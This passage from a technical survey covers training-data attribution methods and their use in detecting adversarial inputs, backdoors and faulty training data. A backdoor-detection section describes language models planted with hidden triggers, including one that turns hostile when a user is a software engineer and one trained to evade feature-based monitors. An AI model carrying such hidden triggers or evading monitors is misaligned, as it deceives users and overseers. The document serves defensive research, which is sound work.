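The Hessian's size is another obstacle. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, which take up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Some methods therefore approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(z_test) by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, which can be done without storing it. EK-FAC, a common alternative, approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices. Either way, the analyst computes the product once for each test example and then compares it with the gradient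 of every training example.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that influence functions can still work in deep learning. It proves that, under certain assumptions that do not include a convex loss, influence functions approximate the derivative taken through a long training run. According to the paper, however, taking that derivative directly tends to predict the results of retraining better.

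### TRAK: a linear model with shortened gradients

TRAK, a widely used method from 2023, replaces the network with a simpler model for which removal is easy to calculate. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, describe its three main steps:

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values.
2. Compute the gradient of the output for each example, and multiply it by a random matrix to shorten it from one number per parameter to a list of k numbers.
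3. Estimate the effect of leaving out training example i with the formula r_i φ_newᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i.

In the formula, φ_i and φ_new are the shortened gradients of the training example and the new input, and Φ is the table of shortened gradients for the whole training set. The number r_i is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. A fuller version also divides by a term that corresponds to 1 − h, but TRAK omits this term because it made little difference in practice. The method then averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness.

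Tong and colleagues found that the linear approximation and the shortening can both cause large errors, so TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of the training examples. It still separates examples with a large influence from those with a small one, so an analyst can use a list of the top hundred examples but should not rely much on their order. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks.

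### MAGIC: differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They fix the random seed and the order of the data, so that the trained model depends only on the weight of each example, and then compute the derivative of the test loss with respect to those weights:

1. Train the model, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct every update.
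2. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go backwards through the updates. At each one, calculate how the weight of every example in that batch affected the test loss through that update, then carry the gradient back to the state before it.
4. Add up the contributions of each example.

To evaluate the scores, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of training examples, retrained, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across the groups. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), where 1 means the orders match perfectly and 0 is chance. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

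Ilyas and Engstrom obtained the Gemma-2B result by fine-tuning the model on about 300,000 instructions and answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The scores therefore do not cover the data from the model's original training. The test examples were 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used the same seed and data order for every retraining and adjusted the optimiser so that the model would respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Across the experiments, accuracy declined as they removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%.

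That decline is expected, because even an exact derivative gives a linear estimate. In the least-squares example, MAGIC would also predict a w of 0.716.

Tracing one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so tracing 200 errors separately would take as much as 600 to 1,000 training runs. But Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can also handle a weighted sum of test losses. An analyst who only wants to know which training examples affect the average loss on night photographs therefore needs a single pass. For separate scores, Chen and colleagues propose two algorithms that measure a few well-chosen combinations and estimate the rest. On a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, each algorithm beat the existing alternatives at its intended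 task.

Long training runs are harder for MAGIC. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model. The backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size removed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, which is close to chance. Over windows of 100 training steps in a larger model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. MAGIC's near-perfect score therefore does not carry over to every training run, and scores from a short window measure only the examples' influence during that part of training.

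### Influence when training is random

MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have gone with different data, so its results may not hold for an analyst who retrains with a new seed. Lee and colleagues found that the examples that mattered in one run mostly did not matter in another. When they scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlation between the scores was at most 0.09. The pattern across types of data was much more stable. For instance, worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts were consistently over-represented among the most influential blocks.

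Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, show that a small change in training can change an example's influence score. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. The first image's score changed greatly under influence functions, TRAK and a third older method.

Averaging over seeds reduces this noise but can hide an example's effect on how much predictions vary between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. They measure the change by the shift in the mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the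 predictions vary much more from run to run. A ranking by mean influence would put the second point lower, even though including it in training makes the model's predictions more consistent.

Panda and colleagues turn the question into a hypothesis test. Imagine training many times with a group of examples and many times without it, then trying to tell from the results which runs included the group. If a test has false-alarm rate α and misses a real removal with probability β, the influence is

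μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative curve. If μ is 0, the test does no better than guessing. If μ is 2, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the removal 64% of the time. The researchers argue that one number is enough because training combines many similar small updates, whose joint effect approaches a normal distribution.

The f-INE method estimates μ without hundreds of retrainings. At many points during training, it compares the gradient of the test loss with the gradients of random batches, with and without the group, and checks how well a threshold separates the two sets of results. To reduce the dependence between measurements, it subtracts the same measurements taken on a second model. It then keeps the threshold that gives the largest μ, which will tend to make examples with no influence appear to have some.

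To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions on each of two political subjects to the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For one subject, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities, and 20% expected from a random ranking. f-INE's scores also varied less between runs, though the comparison used only three runs. On mislabelled digits, f-INE did about as well as TracIn, a simpler method that adds up gradient similarities during training.

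### Do rankings survive small changes in the data?

Scores can also change when the training data change slightly. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) calculate an interval around each TRAK score that should contain the score for every training distribution within a set distance of the original. If the intervals of two examples do not overlap, their order is certified. On CIFAR-10, they could certify none of the pairs they tested using ordinary Euclidean distance between features, but 68.7% using the Mahalanobis distance described earlier.

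The difference comes from the inverse matrix in TRAK's formula, which magnifies directions in which the training data hardly vary. In the researchers' network, the largest variance was about 270,000 times the smallest, so a tiny change in a low-variance direction could change a score greatly. The Mahalanobis distance counts such changes as large and so excludes most of them. The 68.7% therefore describes protection against a different set of changes, and does not mean that the scores became more stable. The researchers also trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18, with 5,130 parameters. This avoids most of the difficulties of deep training, so the result gives no reason to expect the same percentage for a network trained from scratch.

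### Finding faulty training data

Influence scores can reveal some faults in the training set, such as wrong labels. If someone labels a photograph of a stop sign "give way", the model can usually reproduce that label only by training on that photograph, so leaving the photograph out would sharply raise the loss on it. An example's influence on its own loss is called self-influence. Li, Li and Chen flipped 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels and found that a form of self-influence separated the mislabelled images from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97. The 20% of images ranked highest contained 94.1% of the wrong labels, so a reviewer who checked them would find nearly half mislabelled.

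In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) used three image datasets and three tabular datasets to compare four ways of turning influence into a fault score. They estimated influence with TracIn for all four and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

| Signal | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Influence of an example on its own loss | Best at finding random label errors |
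| Marginal influence | Sum of its influences on all validation examples | Worst, because positive and negative values cancel |
| Average absolute influence | Average size of those influences, ignoring their sign | Avoids cancellation but does not reliably find anomalies |
| GD-class | Sums calculated class by class, keeping the lowest | No better than self-influence |

Self-influence was less effective when few labels were wrong or when all the errors were in one class, which is closer to how people mislabel real data. None of the signals found corrupted images or the pictures of clothing that the researchers had added to a set of digits. The network learned to classify the clothing perfectly. The signals probably missed the clothing because the network could learn to classify each clothing image from the others, so leaving out any one of them changes little.

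The results also depend on when in training influence is measured. In one table, self-influence scores from the first pass through the data found every example of an artificially rare class, but scores summed over all of training found almost none. Even the good results are somewhat optimistic, because Myrtakis and colleagues set each threshold using the true share of faulty examples, which an analyst would not know.

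### Checking an estimate by retraining

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so a limited number of retrainings can test it:

1. Before computing any scores, choose the outcome, such as the loss on night photographs, the number of examples to remove and the random seeds.
2. Remove random groups, such as 50 different groups that each contain 1% of the training set. Retrain without each group and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. Check their size as well as their order, because estimates that are all half the true value still have a perfect correlation.
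3. Remove the examples with the most harmful scores. Random groups contain few extreme examples, and *Most Influential Subset Selection* warns that estimates with a high overall correlation can still mislead about those.
4. For comparison, remove random groups of the same size, with the same mix of classes and conditions. Also remove a group that a cheaper method selects, such as the nearest neighbours of the errors.
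5. Retrain each version with several seeds. Within each seed, keep the initial parameters and the order of the remaining examples the same.
6. Report the average difference from random removal, with its uncertainty.

Suppose that, over five seeds, removing the top-ranked group improves accuracy on night photographs by 1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.9 percentage points more than random removal does. The average is 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.2 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 1.55. The ranking has then identified examples that affect accuracy on night photographs. With a single seed, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 points.

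Measuring the effect of single examples takes far more training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test with a small language model and 1,024 training sequences. The researchers picked 50 sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs.

Retraining can also correct a misreading of the scores. In arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. An analyst who looked only at the most harmful blocks might have deleted all the worked examples. When the researchers deleted them, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed an equal number of random blocks, averaged over three seeds. The experiments also show why the mix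 matters in step 4. Removing web text appeared to improve arithmetic by 15 problems, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

A successful removal test does not show what the influential examples have in common with the error. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without all sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and confirmed that the models learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked the same sentences highly. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. To focus the search, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct one. For a misread stop sign, an analyst could likewise subtract each photograph's influence on the "give way"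 output from its influence on the "stop" output. This removes effects that the two outputs share, such as a general response to dark images.

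## Applying influence estimates to adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

Analysts mostly use influence scores to explain known errors, but the scores may also help to find suspicious unlabelled inputs. Because these inputs have no known label, the analyst calculates influence on the loss for the model's own answer, so a "helpful" training example is one that supports that answer, whether or not it is right. When the sign classifier recognises an ordinary stop sign, the most helpful training photographs should be other stop signs with similar features. If an attacker makes the classifier read the sign as "give way", the photographs that support that answer may lie far from the altered image in feature space.

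### Comparing influential examples with nearest neighbours

Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) tested an early version of this idea in *Gradient Similarity*. To save computation, they left the inverse Hessian out of the influence formula and multiplied the gradients of the training and test losses directly. On MNIST, attacks designed to evade their detector either remained detectable, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96, or had to distort the digits heavily.

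The best-known method came a year later, when Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, combined full influence functions with distances in feature space. They built the detector as follows:

1. For each image in a validation set, calculate the influence of every training example on the model's answer, and keep the M most helpful and M most harmful examples.
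2. Rank all the training examples by their distance from the image in feature space, and record the ranks and distances of the 2M selected examples.
3. Attack the validation images and repeat both steps on the altered versions.
4. Train a logistic regression on these ranks and distances to separate ordinary images from altered ones.

They tested the detector with ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the AUROC when they trained the detector on the same attack it had to detect. The last column shows the results of another detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, for comparison.

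| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DeepFool (moves to the nearest class boundary) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| PGD (many small gradient steps) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
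| EAD (a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The distance to the helpful examples provided most of the signal. On CIFAR-10, using features from the second-to-last layer alone, this distance gave an AUROC of 0.998 against DeepFool, the same as all four kinds of measurement together. The other measurements added little against JSMA, but they raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88 against the fast gradient sign method and from 0.97 to 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

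The detector was less reliable on attacks it had not been trained on. Cohen and colleagues trained it only on the fast gradient sign method, using features from every layer of the CIFAR-10 network. It detected that attack almost perfectly but scored only 0.82 on PGD and 0.70 on EAD. With features from the second-to-last layer alone, it scored lower on the fast gradient sign method (0.88) but higher on PGD (0.94) and EAD (0.87). Using every layer apparently made the detector fit details specific to the attack it was trained on.

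Cohen and colleagues also discarded every image that the network misclassified before the attack. Their results therefore do not show whether the detector can tell an adversarial example from an ordinary mistake, which an analyst investigating errors would need to know.

The method is slow because each new image requires an influence calculation for every training example. With 49,000 training images and 1,000 validation images, building the detector requires 49 million influence values, not counting those for the attacked copies. To finish the experiments, the researchers used only a random sample of 10,000 training images when they scored the test set.

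### Attackers who knew about the detector

Cohen and colleagues then modified Carlini and Wagner's attack to also keep the altered image close in feature space to the training examples that had supported the original answer. The table shows the detector's accuracy under each attack and how often the attack failed to fool the classifier.

| Data set | Detector accuracy, ordinary attack | Detector accuracy, informed attack | Ordinary attack fails | Informed attack fails |
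|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 75.2% | 4.3% | 54.0% |

They had weak evidence for concluding that the detector is robust to informed attackers. On SVHN, accuracy fell by almost 20 points. They suggested that the attack succeeded only on the images hardest to defend. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose because the detector also used ranks, which the attack did not target. When the detector used distances alone, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 65.5%.

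The attack also optimized the wrong quantity. It pulled the image towards examples that support the correct answer, while the detector measures the distance to examples that support the wrong one. Keeping the image close to the correct class also makes the classifier harder to fool, which may explain the many failures on SVHN. A stronger attack would pull the image towards typical training examples of the wrong class, and Carlini and Wagner's results with other detectors suggest that this might work better.

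### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether any example from a small trusted set can account for the model's output. The trusted set contains inputs the model is known to process normally, and the analyst does not need the training data. The method mainly targets backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. For example, a backdoored sign classifier might work normally except that it labels any sign with a small yellow sticker "speed limit".

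The method slightly varies the model's weights and checks whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on clean data, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise.
2. After each step t, record the loss on every trusted example and on the test input, using the model's original answer as the label.
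3. Correlate the test input's series of losses with that of each trusted example, and average the results.

With n trusted examples z_i, weights w_t and the original answer ŷ, the score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ_i corr_t(L(z_i, w_t), L((x, ŷ), w_t))

A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the output. The next table shows a made-up case with one trusted example and four sets of weights.

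| Input | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted stop sign | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Stop sign with the sticker | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Weight changes that make the model worse at recognising the trusted sign also make it worse at recognising the ordinary one. How the model classifies the sign with the sticker depends on other weights, so the loss on that sign varies independently. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since a stop sign only needs to resemble other stop signs.

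### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work by looking at how the trusted loss curves around the trained weights. In a sharp direction, a small change in the weights raises the loss on trusted examples considerably, while in a flat direction it hardly matters. If g_k and g′_k are the components of two inputs' loss gradients along direction k, and λ_k is the curvature there, the covariance of their losses is approximately

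Σ_k g_k g′_k / (βλ_k + γ)

The constants β and γ control how far the weights wander. This is the earlier influence formula with a damped Hessian.

A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's ordinary answers, and the model's developers would probably notice. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. If the trusted example's gradient lay only in sharp directions and the triggered input's gradient lay only in flat ones, every product in the influence sum would be zero.

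In practice the separation is only partial. Keenan and colleagues checked it on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. For ordinary inputs, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient, while for triggered inputs it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The theory predicts detection when a combination of overlap and gradient size exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The derivation also assumes that the Hessian has no completely flat directions, which is not true of real networks, so they offer it as intuition.

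The argument is weaker for adversarial examples, because an attacker can target a clean model without hiding anything in its weights. An adversarial image may exploit regularities that the model also uses on ordinary images, and its loss could then vary along with theirs. Experiments are needed to determine whether the method detects such images.

### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of seven backdoor attacks and four image collections, one of which contains German traffic signs. In each case the attacker had altered 5% of the training data. They measured success with the defence effectiveness rating:

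rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that evaluates inputs one at a time also averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It replaces ordinary correlation with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. The version that averages ordinary correlation over all trusted examples scored 0.89.

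Each rating is based on the best possible threshold for that detector, which an analyst could not find without knowing which inputs carry the trigger. The advantage also shrank, to 0.63 against 0.59, when the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training data.

The results on language models were stronger. One model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. Functional attribution detected these prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on internal features reached 0.76. On another model, trained to make triggered and ordinary prompts look alike to a feature-based detector, functional attribution reached 1.00 and the best feature-based detector reached 0.91.

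The trusted set can be small but has to be clean. With only 50 trusted images, one version still had an AUROC of 0.99 on a CIFAR-10 backdoor. Its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of a larger trusted set contained the same trigger as the test images, because those trusted images could account for the backdoor's output. The same share of images with a different trigger had no effect.

Functional attribution took about 0.12 seconds per image, or roughly 0.015 seconds with fewer weight samples. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, it took 26 seconds per prompt, so the researchers suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

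### Preliminary results on adversarial and OOD inputs

Keenan and colleagues report a single experiment on adversarial examples, using one clean CIFAR-10 network. The AUROC was 0.98 for PGD, 0.97 for AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks), 0.89 for Square (which needs only the model's outputs) and 0.88 for the fast gradient sign method. Unlike the 2019 detector, their method did not need to be trained on adversarial examples.

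These figures come from a version that analyses all the test inputs together. It places inputs with similar loss patterns near each other on a map and measures each one's distance from the nearest trusted examples. This suits a fixed test set, but altered images may be easier to find when the set contains many of them, so the method might do worse on a single one. The researchers did not try an attack designed to evade the method.

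For OOD inputs, the loss was replaced with a measure of how far the model's full set of class probabilities moved when the weights changed. The table gives the AUROC for new classes similar to the known ones (near) and for very different images (far).

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, one input at a time | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
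| Functional attribution, all inputs together | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Functional attribution did best only on very different images, and only when it could use the whole test set. On similar classes, the nearest-neighbour score did at least as well as functional attribution, even though feature distance can miss new classes that share features with known ones. The nearest-neighbour score also needs much less computation.

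Results on other unusual behaviour also depend on the test. Keenan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 1.00 on a language model trained to do sums correctly for "Alice" and incorrectly for "Bob". But Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) that such tests usually became harder when many different names replaced these two, so a detector may partly be recognising the name. Their own detectors, which did not use training influence, worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

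### Manipulating the scores themselves

Someone who supplies training data can also manipulate influence scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a scheme in which a developer pays suppliers according to how often their examples rank among the 100 most influential for a validation example. Outliers that the model fits poorly have large loss gradients, so they tend to get large scores. In the "outlier attack", a dishonest supplier takes real images, makes small adversarial changes that raise an existing model's loss, and keeps the correct labels. The supplier needs only the model's answers to do this.

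Altering 100 images in a set of 11,000 MNIST digits raised the supplier's share of the payments from 1.0% to 6.3%. Across five experiments with images and text, the outlier attack raised the share to between 1.85 and 6.44 times its original value. Another attack, which uses substitute models trained on similar data, raised it to between 2.06 and 4.56 times. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, compared with 1.76% for the outlier attack. Part of the outlier attack's increase on CIFAR-10, the smallest reported, may therefore be an effect that any change to the images would have.

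*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that a related measure, the memorization score, can also be manipulated. This score estimates how much a model's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example.

A model's developer can change influence scores without changing the training data. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors were owed payment. They then trained it further on those 15 while making it partly forget the other five. The 15 books' share under the attribution method TRAK fell from 72% to 26%, even though a language model judge matched the output to the right book more often than before. Under another method, LoGra, the share fell only to 60%. The model also became worse at predicting unseen passages from the 15 books,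 so it had lost some of what it had learned from them.

The likely reason is that further training shrinks the gradients of well-learned examples. An example's influence score can therefore reflect how well the model has learned it, with lower scores for better-learned examples. Analysts tracing errors in data from outside suppliers should check whether the top-ranked examples are outliers that rank highly for many unrelated inputs.

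### When no training example explains an input

If an input scores lower than nearly all held-out ordinary inputs, that is evidence that the model processes it unusually. Finding the cause requires other checks.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| An adversarial change | Photograph the same sign again and see whether the answer changes |
| A new class or condition | Have a person label the input |
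| A valid rare case | Search the full training set for a few close matches that the trusted set lacks |
| A backdoor | Look for a shared detail among flagged inputs that get the same answer, then remove it |
| A poor influence estimate | Repeat the calculation with a new random seed and compare it with another method |

Rare cases are easy to mistake for attacks. Suppose the classifier learned an unusual sign from two training photographs, and the trusted set has no photographs of that sign. The model may classify a new photograph of the sign correctly, but the loss on that photograph would have little in common with the losses on the trusted examples. Even if one of 250 trusted photographs showed the sign, the average similarity over the whole set would barely rise.

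A model may handle an unexplained input correctly, and even if it fails, the training data may have contained the right examples.

A high score does not rule out an attack or an error either. The trusted set may contain the same fault, or an attacker may have made the input match the expected pattern. An ordinary misclassification can also score highly. If a worn stop sign looks like a give-way sign, many genuine photographs of give-way signs will support the wrong answer.

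## Deciding which training data to remove, relabel or add

Deleting training examples just because an analyst has traced errors to them is risky. An influence score only estimates how removing an example would change one chosen loss, and does not explain why the example is harmful. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, deleting a type of example that often ranked as harmful ruined the model. It is safer to use the scores to choose which examples people inspect first, and to decide what to do with those examples based on what the inspection finds.

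### A procedure for flagged examples

For each flagged photograph, the analyst can take these steps in order:

1. Open the original file and compare it with the version the model receives. An unexpected difference points to a fault in the software.
2. Ask at least two people to label the photograph without showing them the given label or the model's answer.
3. Decide whether the finished system could meet such an input in its intended use.
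4. Use the model's features to find similar photographs in the training set, and count them.

| Finding | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The file is damaged, repeated or badly converted | Repair it or delete it, then check everything from the same camera or export |
| Wrong label | The reviewers agree on a different label | Relabel it and keep it; if they disagree with each other, record the share of votes for each class or set the photograph aside |
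| Rare but valid | The reviewers confirm the label, and there are few similar photographs | Keep it, and collect more like it or give it more weight |
| Irrelevant to the intended use | The label is right, but the system will never meet such an input | Delete it if retraining without it does no harm |

The file check comes first because reviewers cannot reliably label a photograph that the software has cropped or darkened. The last row needs the most caution because a photograph that seems irrelevant may still be useful. For example, a photograph of an American stop sign may seem irrelevant to a European classifier, but it can help the model recognise a red octagon in poor light.

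When many thousands of examples are flagged, the analyst needs to sort them before anyone reviews them. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, scored every example by its distance from the class boundary, how much the model's answer changed after further training on other data, how well an ensemble of models agreed, how confident those models were, and whether models trained with differential privacy still classified it correctly. Differentially private training limits each example's effect and adds noise, so the model cannot memorise single examples.

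The five rankings mostly agreed, but their disagreements were informative. If an image lay near the decision boundary and the private models got it wrong, but the ensemble was confident about it, the ordinary models had probably memorised it. These images were often mislabelled or ambiguous, such as "shirts" that looked like dresses. If an image ranked as an outlier only for the private models, it tended to be a rare but valid example. This rule found all the handwritten 1s with serifs in MNIST's training set.

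### Typical examples, outliers and wrong labels

Carlini and colleagues also tested which examples produce the best models. They ranked the training images by typicality, measured as distance from the class boundary, and trained models on slices of 5,000 images. On MNIST, the least typical slice gave the best model, with nearly 99% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best slice began at the 60th percentile of typicality and gave 77% accuracy. Typical CIFAR-10 examples gave better models for training sets of up to about 20,000 images, and outliers gave better models for larger sets.

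To test robustness, they compared models trained on 5,000 typical images with models trained on 5,000 outliers. On CIFAR-10 and a similar set of clothing images, an attacker had to make larger changes to fool the models trained on typical images. But these models were about as robust as one trained on the whole data set, so discarding the other images did not improve robustness.

These results date from 2019, and later work helps to explain why the best choice varies. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested two popular scores that treat hard examples as the most valuable. One counts how often the model forgets an example during training, and the other measures the model's error on the example early in training. With clean labels, they could remove the easiest 40% or so of their CIFAR-10 training set and the easiest 90% or so of their MNIST set with little loss of accuracy.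 Removing the same amounts at random lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points more on CIFAR-10, and the difference was smaller on MNIST.

When many labels were replaced at random, removing the easiest examples first severely reduced accuracy, because mislabelled examples are hard to learn and so stayed in the training set until the end. Removing the hardest first kept accuracy stable and initially improved it. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical example of the same effect, in which a classifier for noisy data improves when retrained without the examples it first got wrong. Deleting hard examples can therefore help when many of them have wrong labels, but if most are rare and valid, it removes the most useful training data.

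Freese and Theunissen also found that an example's value depends on which other examples remain in the set. A photograph may be redundant while nine similar ones remain, but important once they are removed. When very few examples were left, random removal did better than removal by either score in either order. An analyst who removes data in several rounds should therefore recalculate the scores after each round.

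### Outlier gradient analysis

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, search for harmful examples without computing the inverse Hessian. In the influence formula, the gradient of the test loss and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training example, so only the example's own gradient sets it apart. They also argue that most training examples help a trained model, which would make the harmful ones a minority with unusual gradients. Their method has three steps:

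1. Compute the gradient of the trained model's loss on each training example.
2. Run an outlier detector on the gradients. The researchers tried an isolation forest and two simple measures of size, the sum of the gradient's absolute values (L1) and its ordinary length (L2).
3. Remove a chosen number of the most unusual examples and retrain.

Even if harmful training examples are unusual, some harmless ones may be too. A rare but valid sign can also have a large gradient, and the size of the gradient does not show whether training on that example helps or harms other predictions.

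The main test used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 whose labels contain real mistakes by paid annotators. The researchers removed 5% of the training images and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-34, with two other ways of choosing images for comparison.

| Images removed | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, wrong labels |
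|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 89.2% | 82.3% | 57.4% |
| Lowest margin | 91.3% | 90.1% | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Highest self-influence | 92.1% | 89.6% | 83.0% | 59.5% |
| Outlier gradients, isolation forest | 91.4% | 90.2% | 83.7% | 61.0% |
| Outlier gradients, L1 | 91.9% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 60.3% |
| Outlier gradients, L2 | 92.2% | 90.3% | 83.0% | 61.4% |

All the methods improved accuracy. The best outlier detector beat the simpler margin rule by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but the best detector varied between columns, and an analyst would not know in advance which to use. The analyst would also have to guess how many images to remove. With 40% of the labels wrong, even a perfect detector that removes 5% of the images leaves seven out of eight wrong labels in place.

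Identifying wrong labels more accurately does not always give a better model. On an artificial set of 250 training points, the L1 and L2 measures identified wrong labels with 98% accuracy and the isolation forest with 96%. Removing the flagged points and retraining lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87% with L1 or L2 but raised it to 96% with the isolation forest. The test set had only 100 points, so the drop is three extra errors.

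Chhabra and colleagues also tested the method under distribution shift, using US census data to predict income. The training and test data came from different years, different states, or both. The researchers switched to a detector that accepts examples of normal data and gave it the test set as those examples. When the state changed, the retrained model scored 0.806, compared with 0.789 for the isolation forest. When only the year changed, it scored 0.777, slightly below the 0.778 for self-influence.

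Because the method used the test set to choose the training data, these scores may overstate how well the model would do on new data. The comparison also omits a model trained on all the data, so it cannot show whether removing data helped.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

Adversarial training is a common way to raise robust accuracy. Each step alters the images within a set limit to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered images with their original labels. Hard examples can do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

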